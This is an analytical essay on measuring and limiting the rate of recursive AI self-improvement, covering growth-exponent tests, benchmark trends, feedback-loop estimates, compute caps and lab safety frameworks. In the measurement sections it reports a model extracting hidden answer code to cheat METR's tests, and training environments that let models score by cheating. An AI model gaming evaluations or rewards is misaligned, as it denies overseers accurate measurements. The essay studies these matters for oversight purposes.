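The improvement rate comes from subtracting one score from the next, which magnifies errors. If capability rises by 1.2 points a month and each score has an error of 1 point, the monthly difference has an error of 1.4 points, more than the rise itself. In some months capability would seem to fall, giving a negative rate, which has no logarithm. Errors in the capability scores also tend to flatten the line. In the simplest case, if the variance of the errors is half that of true capability (both on the logarithmic scale), a true p of 1.5 is measured as 1. Jafari and colleagues recognise this bias and propose standard corrections,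 such as smoothing the data.

Their decision rule is a bigger problem. It assumes that p is at most 1 and raises an alarm only if the estimate exceeds 1 by more than 1.645 standard errors, the threshold for a test at the 5 per cent level. A sustained period without an alarm counts towards certifying that growth is not singular. The table compares this rule with one that certifies safety only if the data show that p is below 1.

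| Estimate of p | Standard error | Preprint's rule | Rule that requires evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | Alarm | Not safe |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | Safe | Not safe |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Safe | Not safe |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | Safe | Safe |

The first two rows have the same estimate, but only the laboratory with the worse data passes. A laboratory could therefore get the certificate by testing its models rarely and carelessly. According to the preprint's summary, its tests "fail safe under ambiguity", but this one is easier to pass when the data are more ambiguous.

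The certificate also requires the improvement rate to stay under a limit that satisfies the Osgood condition. This requirement alone rules out a singularity, regardless of p, so the test is unnecessary if the limit is secure. If the limit isn't secure, the test can't make up for it.

The preprint also gives a formula for the number of observations, m, needed to detect that p exceeds 1 by a margin δ:

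m ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² × σ²/(δ² × τ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the improvement rate, and τ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of capability. For a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detection, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842, so the bracket squared is 6.18. If both standard deviations are 0.5 and the margin is 0.1, the result is 6.18/0.01, or about 620 observations.

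With monthly data, collecting that many observations would take more than 50 years. More frequent tests would help only if each one supplied new information and capability changed enough over the period to give the required spread of 0.5. If capability rises steadily, that spread means a five- to sixfold rise. At 10 per cent a month, this takes 18 months, so evaluators would need more than one independent measurement every day. A margin of 0.5 requires only 25 observations, so a strongly explosive process might be detectable. But a process with p = 1.1 is also singular, and it would be harder to detect.

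### What a finite record can't settle

Even perfect data would leave the question open because, as Ord points out, faster growth over one range of capability can make up for slow growth over another.

Suppose the improvement rate equals I per year until capability reaches 1,000, and I²/1,000 after that. Starting from 1, capability grows exponentially for 6.9 years, and evaluators correctly measure a p of 1 the whole time. Capability then becomes infinite within a year. The reverse can also happen. If the rate is I² until capability reaches 1,000 and 1,000 × I after that, evaluators measure a p of 2 up to that point, but capability never becomes infinite.

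Ord still regards a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a p below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at how p has been changing, and at how far and how fast developers could shorten the feedback cycle. He expects measurement to be of little use when p is close to 1, because small differences there have enormous effects and measures of intelligence are rough.

A regulator who has already chosen a safe limit needs to know only how fast capability is rising, on the same scale as the limit, and doesn't need p. Evaluators already measure something close to this rate.

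### Measurements of progress in 2026

METR's time horizons are easy to understand, but they have a ceiling. The tasks take people at most 16 hours, and METR says its current tests can't be used to estimate longer horizons. On the stricter version of the measure, which requires 80 per cent reliability, the best model in early 2026 was still well below that limit, at 70 minutes, according to Chan and colleagues. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) began to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model had exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty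 and colleagues, 2026) warned that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number, so it depends less on any single test. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.

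A speed limit for this index would need a carefully chosen unit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that implies a gain of about 15 points for each tenfold rise in effective compute, and defines capability as the exponential of the index. The table expresses a 14-point rise in three ways and compares it with a limit of 10 per cent a month, which compounds to a 3.1-fold rise in a year.

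| Scale | Rise in one year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The index itself, if it stands at 150 | 9 per cent | Yes |
| Effective compute | 8.6-fold | No |
| Exponential of the index | 1.2 million-fold | No |

A limit in index points per year would avoid the confusion, and evaluators could detect a large breach fairly quickly. Suppose a laboratory tests six models at equal intervals over half a year, and the scores scatter by 3 points around the trend. The measured speed has a standard error of about 7 points a year. If the true speed had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, a test at the 5 per cent level would detect the change about 60 per cent of the time. With twelve models over a full year, the standard error would fall below 3 points a year, and the test would almost always detect a doubling.

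The longer period makes the measurement out of date. A trend fitted to a year of data describes the speed in the middle of that year, so the controller is in effect using a six-month-old figure. In the earlier throttle example, that delay was enough to push growth well above the limit.

### Has progress already doubled?

Anthropic tries to detect a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, which it treats as a sign of dramatic acceleration. In September, METR (2026) examined whether AI had already accelerated the company's research that much, or would do so with the new model Claude Opus 5.5. METR had ten working days of access to run tests on five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

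METR then conducted a longer investigation with much deeper access to the company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the main result was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

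That interval is too wide for a controller, because an official deciding whether to tighten a limit could use it to justify almost any answer. The interval extends from well below a doubling, the point at which Forethought would have laboratories pause, to the threefold speed-up that Forethought considers very dangerous (though it measures from a different starting period).

The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz writes that, from public models alone, one could argue that there had been a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding that nothing yet blocks further acceleration.

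Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research that its Claude models lead under human supervision. The company reported in September that this share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, but it used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures how much of the research AI leads, not how fast the research is progressing. It also can't rise above 100 per cent, while improvement might continue long after that point.

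OpenAI's figures come from real tasks that its researchers gave to AI agents. iXBT reports that between March and the autumn, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding in 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If they hand over harder work each month, the success rate could stay flat while capability rises.

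Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), takes such workplace data as evidence that benchmarks exaggerate progress. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real research is messier. He points out that the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents could do with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's horizons predicted. The change in delegated work might explain some of this gap, but probably nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. For a regulator, the disagreement is about which quantity to limit, since rapid progress on well-defined tasks may be enough to speed up AI research even if agents still struggle with ordinary office work.

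### How strong is the feedback loop?

Rapid AI progress can come from more chips and staff, so a measured speed-up doesn't show whether progress has become self-sustaining. Burtsev argues that the slope of a benchmark graph alone can't show whether gains are amplifying one another.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback loop in AI research. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They estimate an elasticity for each step and multiply the three. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of people and chips.

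The first figure the economists use is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing is needed to train a model of given ability, has roughly tripled each year. They assume that research effort has also tripled, which makes the return 1. The second figure is the effect of efficiency on capability, which is 6.5 on the Epoch scale. The third is how much each additional point on that scale raises research productivity. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the economists estimate around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The loop strength is the product of the three figures, 1 × 6.5 × 0.09, or roughly 0.6, and they think it has been rising recently. For it to reach 1, each point would have to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

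This calculation avoids the problem with the preprint's p. Changing the capability scale would change the figures for individual steps but not their product, because the loop begins and ends with algorithms and capability is only an intermediate stage.

The inputs are still very uncertain. Published estimates of algorithmic progress include 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at the largest scale and tenfold a year for the whole development process. If research effort triples each year, the 2.5-fold estimate raises the threshold from 15 to 18 per cent, while the tenfold estimate lowers it to 7 per cent. With a threshold of 7 per cent, the same 9 per cent effect would mean that progress is already self-sustaining.

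The 9 per cent is also hard to check. In one METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gave a figure of about four times. People's impressions of their own productivity may be a poor measure of how much research a laboratory gets done in total. Cunningham and colleagues describe another method, which estimates the effect from the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI models. If that share were a tenth, their formula would give only 1.5 to 3 per cent per index point, but they found no data on the actual share.

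Earlier researchers studied a narrower loop, in which existing software makes it easier to write better software. Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025), who estimated from historical data that this loop alone is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. The data come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so the estimates don't show what happens when AI systems do a large part of it.

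All of these calculations describe the present. Cunningham and colleagues point out that loop strength might stay above 1 only briefly, for example if AI quickly improved one part of the training process and the parts it couldn't improve then limited progress.

### Better measurements

AI labs could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask each lab to report how fast its algorithmic efficiency is growing, how it divides research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of its technical advances came from AI. They also suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing to see which matters more. That would be expensive, so a lab could start by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

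Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures. The most useful for a speed limit is the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed test score. If a laboratory needs half as much computing as it did a year ago, its efficiency has doubled. Unlike a benchmark index, this measure has a natural zero. However, it doesn't capture new abilities that no amount of computing would have produced before, and a laboratory might have to train extra models to measure it.

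Most of the other measures concern how AI changes the research process, including how researchers spend their time, how computing is divided between activities, which actions AI systems may take without approval, and how often those systems try to subvert the work. Chan and colleagues recommend reading these measures together since, for instance, more use of AI in major decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI-written work were also rising. They also suggest that companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence.

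A controller would also need a threshold for acting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues don't give a clear level at which automation becomes excessive. Anthropic has published figures on AI's role in its research and on its ability to oversee AI agents, but it has not proposed thresholds for those figures at which limits would take effect.

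## Would limits on compute, power or cycle time hold the rate down?

A controller can cap a data centre's power or computing, but developers can offset the cap with more efficient algorithms. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how much AI progress comes from more computing rather than better algorithms.

### From electricity to a speed limit

Jafari and colleagues derive their service envelope from a data centre's electricity supply. Transformers and wiring waste some of the power, the cooling system uses some, and some leaks away in the chips without doing any computing. Suppose a site draws 1.5 gigawatts (GW), loses 10 per cent in conversion and another 10 per cent to leakage, and has a cooling system that removes five units of heat for each unit of electricity it uses. The usable power is then

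1.5 × 0.9 × 5/6 × 0.9 = 1.01 GW

Landauer's principle turns this into a limit on computation. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least k_B × T × ln 2 joules, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, slightly above room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One gigawatt therefore allows at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures a second.

The data centre also has a limited input-output bandwidth, B_io, and a limited memory bandwidth, B_mem, both in bits per second. Jafari and colleagues multiply each of the three limits by y, the capability gained per bit processed, and take the smallest result as the service rate:

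m(t) = y × min{P/(k_B × T × ln 2), B_io, B_mem}

P is the usable power. The improvement rate can't exceed m(t) × φ(I), where φ describes how much capability the same training effort yields at different capability levels. Theorem 3 of the preprint shows that, under limits of this form, capability cannot become infinite in finite time if power and bandwidth have fixed maximums, y is constant and φ satisfies the Osgood condition.

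In practice, the power term would never be the smallest of the three. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 700 watts and performs up to about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. That is 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 250 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Even if each operation had to erase a thousand bits, the chip would use 250,000 times the minimum.

A gigawatt could run about 1.4 million of these chips if nothing else in the building used power. Together, their main memories can move about 4 × 10¹⁹ bits a second, and by Landauer's principle, erasing that many bits a second takes a minimum of about a tenth of a watt. According to the formula, a power cap would have no effect until it cut the supply from a gigawatt to a tenth of a watt. A real cap would have an effect much sooner, because operators would have to switch off chips.

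Using the measured energy consumption of chips would make the power term realistic. But engineers keep making chips more efficient, so each generation would do more computing with the same power, and the physical minimum for energy use is too far below current levels to stop them soon.

The bandwidth terms set much tighter limits, but these depend on software. An H100 can perform about 300 operations for each byte it reads from main memory, and programmers can do more training per byte by reusing data already on the chip. The formula assigns the same fixed value to a bit read from memory as to a bit erased.

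### Capability gained per bit

The constant y is the weakest part of the derivation. Jafari and colleagues define it as the largest capability gain per bit, after allowing for hardware and software inefficiencies, but they don't estimate it. Their formula for the error in the power limit adds up the uncertainties in power, temperature, cooling and electrical efficiency but omits the uncertainty in y.

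Better algorithms raise y. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. By this measure, a data centre with the same chips and power supply would have become 700 times as productive.

If y rises steadily because human researchers keep finding better algorithms, Theorem 3 still rules out a singularity, but growth could be far faster than one would expect from the power supply. Suppose φ(I) = I and the service rate starts at 0.5 a year. Capability can rise at most 4.5-fold in three years if y is constant, but about 138,000-fold on the same power if y triples every year.

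If AI systems improve the algorithms, y rises with capability and the guarantee may fail. If y grows as I^s and φ as I^q, the limit on the improvement rate grows as I^(q+s), which satisfies the Osgood condition only if q + s is at most 1.

For example, let q be 0.5 and s be 0.7. A test of φ alone would pass, because q is below 1. But the limit grows as I^1.2. If capability starts at 1 and follows this limit, beginning at a rate of 0.1 a month, the equation reaches a singularity after 50 months without any extra power. Halving the power delays the singularity to month 100. (A minimum cycle time would again prevent an actual singularity, but not a very fast rise.)

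Jafari and colleagues include this effect in their preprint's equations by giving algorithmic efficiency its own term, which rises with capability. They say that growth can be singular "even with frozen resources" if q + s exceeds 1. Unless algorithms eventually stop improving, this contradicts their claim that a fixed power supply prevents a singularity whenever φ satisfies the Osgood condition.

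There may well be a maximum y that no algorithm can exceed. A limit based on that maximum would be valid, but nobody knows its value, and it could be far above what present algorithms achieve.

Measurements might at least show that y is rising. Jafari and colleagues would estimate φ by dividing the observed improvement rate by the service rate and comparing the result with capability. If they assumed y was constant while it was actually rising, the fitted φ would grow as I^(q+s). A regulator might notice this in time, but would learn only that a power cap was not enough.

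### What a compute cap removes

The effect of a cap can be worked out from the preprint's formula for the total elasticity, which is the sum of q, s and three resource terms, for computing, data and energy. Each resource term is the product of two elasticities. If one per cent more computing speeds up improvement by 0.5 per cent, and one per cent more capability brings in 0.6 per cent more computing, the computing term is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

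A cap stops computing from growing with capability, so the computing term falls to zero. The table applies this to two invented laboratories.

| Term | Laboratory A | A with computing and energy frozen | Laboratory B | B with computing and energy frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, q | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Algorithms, s | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Computing | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Data | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
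| Energy | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The freeze brings laboratory A's total below 1 but leaves laboratory B's above it, because most of B's acceleration comes from algorithms. If extra effort brought diminishing returns, every term except q would shrink. Halving those terms would reduce B's total to 0.95 even without a cap, so a regulator would need to know how fast returns diminish to tell whether a cap was necessary.

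A cap would also slow laboratory B, even though it couldn't stop the acceleration. Ord takes his model of research done entirely by AI from a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and three co-authors. With the amount of computing, C, written out, it becomes

dI/dt = δ × C^λ × I^(1+λ−β)

where, as before, λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. Computing affects the speed but not the exponent on I. If λ is 0.8, a tenfold cut in computing makes progress 6.3 times slower at every level of efficiency. Whether progress accelerates still depends on whether λ exceeds β.

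In a model by Cunningham and colleagues that includes the revenue from AI, acceleration is self-sustaining if three feedbacks add up to more than 1. The first runs through better algorithms, the second through revenue that pays for training compute and data, and the third through revenue that pays for experiments and for running AI researchers. They roughly estimate the algorithmic feedback at 0.6. If the other two added 0.5, the total would be 1.1, and a cap that stopped new spending on compute could bring it back below 1. Such a cap would not be enough if the algorithmic feedback alone rose above 1.

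### Can AI labour replace computing?

A cap on compute would hold the rate down much more effectively if discovering better algorithms took ever more compute. Researchers have to test their ideas, often by training models, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and computing, and computing is fixed. The table shows how much research effort rises as AI labour increases.

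| Increase in labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 10,000-fold | 2.00-fold | 100-fold | 2,550-fold |
| Unlimited | 2-fold | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If the elasticity is below 1 and computing is fixed, extra labour eventually makes no difference. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that an explosion driven by software alone would then require algorithmic progress to accelerate even with a constant human staff. They find such acceleration implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is that λ exceeds β, as in the Davidson model. If it is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its share of research, so λ would have to exceed 2β if labour and computing had equal shares.

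Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the laboratories used far more of it per employee, which implies an elasticity of 2.58.

They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. As the largest models grow, each realistic experiment needs more chips, so experiments have become more expensive relative to staff. With this change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

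The data are not enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assumed that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A change in the ratio over the years would affect the estimates, though a constant error would not.

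How much compute limits the rate of improvement depends on how well researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can predict the behaviour of the largest model from one a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as constant. If AI systems became better than people at choosing small experiments and interpreting the results, compute would limit progress less, even without new chips.

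But some algorithmic gains may appear only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms improve about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. A cap that kept models small might therefore also slow algorithmic progress.

A limit on the size of training runs could speed up the search for better algorithms unless it also covered research computing. Whitfill and Wu measure the number of frontier experiments by dividing research computing by the computing used to train the frontier model. Suppose a laboratory uses 300 units for training and 100 for research, and a regulator limits training to 150. If the laboratory moves the spare 150 units to research, the ratio rises from 0.33 to 1.67, so it can run five times as many experiments relative to the size of its models.

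### How strong are software returns?

If labour can replace computing, the pace of progress depends on whether efficiency rises fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research. The return to software research is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If the return is above 1, each doubling of efficiency provides more than enough AI labour for the next, and progress accelerates.

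Published estimates lie on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several. Erdil and co-authors estimated 0.83 from computer chess. Davidson and Houlden estimated 1.2 from computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Ho and Whitfill estimated 1.89 from language models, and Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4.

Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07. The efficiency of AI models on fixed tasks has risen about 2.5-fold a year, slightly faster than research staff, which has grown about 2.4-fold. The 95 per cent interval, 0.45 to 2.52, is consistent with both rapid acceleration and progress that fades away.

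The model's second condition is that AI must keep learning to do research tasks that only people could do before, because otherwise those tasks limit overall progress. In Tadepalli's baseline, if AI could do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise research capacity only about sixfold. Automation without greater efficiency isn't enough either, because computing limits how much work AI can do. If a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough computing to do the work of another 1,000, its capacity can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers, however many tasks AI learns.

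Tadepalli estimates that AI is learning new tasks much faster than self-sustaining acceleration requires, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. In simulations with computing and human staff fixed, acceleration sustained itself in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, because the inputs come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest gains.

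These simulations test a strict compute cap, under which nobody adds any chips. But they count only the compute that runs AI researchers, and leave out shortages of compute for training and experiments, where Whitfill and Wu found that a cap might be most effective. The evidence therefore supports using a cap to slow progress, but a regulator couldn't rely on one to stop acceleration.

### What decides whether gains amplify

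Burtsev separates the pace of research from the strength of its feedback. Capability in his model is a logarithmic measure of how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. The improvement rate is

dI/dt = r × f(I) × e^(feedback)

Here r is research throughput, which rises with staff, money and computing. The function f falls as easy improvements run out. The feedback depends on capability at an earlier time because the loop has a delay, τ.

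The recursive reproduction number is then

R = χ × g/h

The potential gain, g, is how much a small rise in capability would increase later research productivity if none of the gain were lost in the development process. χ is the fraction that survives that process. The hardening rate, h, is how much the same rise reduces productivity by using up easy improvements. If g is 3, χ is 0.5 and h is 1, a capability gain of 0.01 makes later research 1.5 per cent more productive through feedback and 1 per cent less productive through hardening. R is then 1.5, and small gains are amplified.

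Research throughput doesn't appear in R. To see why, suppose a small extra gain, x, lifts capability above its expected path. The extra gain changes at the rate

dx/dt = v × [χ × g × x(t − τ) − h × x(t)]

where v is the current speed of progress. Doubling v doubles the feedback, but it also doubles the speed at which research gets harder. The balance between them, and therefore R, stays the same.

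Higher throughput makes amplification faster, up to a limit. Suppose R is 1.5, the delay τ is half a year, and research is slow enough that hardening alone would reduce its productivity by about 10 per cent a year. An extra gain takes 15 years to double. Doubling takes 2.4 years if research is ten times as fast, and one year if it is a hundred times as fast. The delay limits growth to ln R/τ, however high the throughput. Here that limit is 0.81 a year, or a doubling about every ten months.

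A compute cap lowers v, which slows amplification but does not necessarily end it. Burtsev notes that compute can also affect R indirectly, for instance if laboratories need it to test AI-written research. A cap that left promising work untested would reduce χ, the fraction of gains that survives.

### Growth with a fixed frontier

Burtsev's reference scenarios assume that a single research paradigm, such as today's approach to building AI, can raise capability from 0 to a limit of 1. Research gets harder as capability approaches that limit, so R eventually falls below 1. Before that, χ rises from 0.5 towards 1 as laboratories get better at absorbing AI-written work.

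The table varies only the potential gain. For illustration, Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Burtsev set the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 24 years without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys.

| Potential gain, g | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
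|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Nobody has measured g, and Burtsev doesn't offer these dates as forecasts. But the table shows that keeping R below 1 wouldn't keep progress at its old pace. With a potential gain of 0.5, R stays well below 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. At the other extreme, the transition from AGI to superintelligence takes less time than the half-year delay in the loop, so a controller with six-month-old measurements could miss it altogether.

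Halving research throughput would at most double the times in the table. It would leave R unchanged at every level of capability.

Burtsev also considers a hardware shortage that stops developers from running systems they know how to build. In one example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as AGI, and the available computing grows by 28 per cent a year. If the supply is twice what AGI needs when AGI arrives, it takes another 15.6 years to reach the level needed for superintelligence. In the scenario with a potential gain of 3, this shortage lengthens the transition by nearly four years.

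Freezing the supply of computing might not delay the transition, even if capacity were 50 times too small when the freeze began. If better algorithms cut the computing requirement threefold each year, they would close that gap in 3.6 years, and the software wouldn't be ready until year 11.8. If a freeze did hold back deployment, developers could keep improving their designs in the meantime, so lifting it might cause a sudden jump.

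### Several laboratories

Laboratories that share discoveries can have a joint reproduction number above 1 even if each is below 1 alone. Burtsev calculates the joint number from a matrix. Here, two laboratories each have a number of 0.7 on their own and pick up each other's discoveries with a transfer of 0.5:

| | From A's gains | From B's gains |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on laboratory A | 0.7 | 0.5 |
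| Effect on laboratory B | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The network's reproduction number is the spectral radius of this matrix, which here is the factor by which gains eventually multiply each cycle. Suppose laboratory A makes an extra gain of 1. After one cycle, A has 0.7 and laboratory B has 0.5, for a total of 1.2. After two cycles, A has 0.74 and B has 0.70, for a total of 1.44. The total grows by 20 per cent each cycle, so the network's reproduction number is 1.2. If A were alone, its gain would shrink to 0.7 after one cycle and 0.49 after two.

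One careful laboratory wouldn't be enough to prevent this. If A reduced its own number from 0.7 to 0.4 and the transfers stayed the same, the network's number would still be 1.07. Halving both transfers instead would bring it to 0.95, but could also slow the spread of safety research. If discoveries flowed in only one direction, the network's number would be 0.7, because a gain would never return to the laboratory that made it.

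In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three laboratories share discoveries freely, while in another the laboratories keep most of their work private. The sharing laboratories put in 20 per cent less research effort but move from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years instead of 6.1, even though none of them would amplify gains alone. A limit on each laboratory's computing would reduce research effort, but wouldn't necessarily reduce sharing between them.

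### Which levers work best?

The best intervention depends on how fast research is already moving. The table shows how long a small extra gain takes to double after each intervention, starting from the earlier example with R at 1.5 and a half-year delay. The slow pace is close to the starting point of Burtsev's scenarios, and the fast pace is a hundred times faster.

| Intervention | Slow research | Fast research |
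|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 1.0 year |
| Halve research throughput | 29 years | 1.2 years |
| Double the delay to one year | 16 years | 1.9 years |
| Let a third less of each gain back into research | Never doubles | Never doubles |

Reducing the share of gains that goes back into research has the largest effect, because it lowers R directly. A regulator could, for example, bar AI systems from some parts of the work on their successors. But nobody has measured χ or g, so the regulator wouldn't know how strict to make the rule. The share would have to fall by a third if R is 1.5, and by two-thirds if R is 3.

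A minimum cycle time, such as AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, ranks second among these limits, but it is the most dependable when research is fast because it rules out a singularity whatever R is. It would have to cover even the fastest loops, including agents that rewrite their own software. Even if it did, an extra gain could grow up to 16-fold a year with a half-year cycle and an R of 4.

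A cap on total computing ranks third. It works best while research is slow, and it might stop acceleration altogether if AI researchers can't do without more experiments. To have that effect, it would have to cover training, experiments and running the AI researchers together. A power cap on a single data centre is weaker because developers can install more efficient chips or move the work elsewhere. A limit on training runs alone ranks last because it could free computing for research that makes the limit less effective.

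## Could laboratories and states be held to such limits?

A limit on how fast AI improves would need someone to set it, a way to check that developers obeyed it, a consequence for breaking it, and a way to deal with rivals who ignored it. The closest existing rules are AI companies' safety policies, which include thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their work.

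### Thresholds for automated AI research

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI that can improve AI. A model reaches the lower level, "High", if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have as an assistant in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. At that level, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

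The test of pace is a very loose limit on the improvement rate. In OpenAI's example, a generation takes only four weeks, so if the company needed three months to confirm the pace, it would complete three generations before halting. The limit also stops applying once the safeguards exist, so development could then continue at five times the old speed or faster. A controller would instead start with a small reduction in speed and keep adjusting it.

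Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has a threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, but gives no number. Another threshold covers AI that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Reaching either threshold leads mainly to tighter security and a safety review, with no set reduction in speed. Anthropic's test, a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, is much stricter than OpenAI's, but it too detects only a single crossing of a threshold.

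Anthropic came closer to rate control in April 2026, when it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These are software environments in which a model practises tasks and receives scores for its results. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had been producing environments faster than its systems and reviewers could vet them, and some had flaws that let a model earn a high score by cheating. The company found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could be used for training again.

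In effect, Anthropic compared the growth of an input with the growth of oversight, and stopped the input until oversight caught up. But no measured limit triggered the freeze, and the company did it only once. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

### Who would set the limit?

Ord mentions three possible sources of restrictions on recursive self-improvement: legislation, industry practice and the internal policies of companies. Companies have the advantage of seeing the evidence first. OpenAI tested its Astra model over a few days in early August and concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber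 capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's own framework then required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. No regulator ordered the slowdown, and a White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

A company can change a limit it set for itself. Eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI said it was revising the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version might well be stricter, since OpenAI wants it to cover training as well as release. Anthropic loosened its commitment in February 2026. It had promised to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, but under its new policy it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

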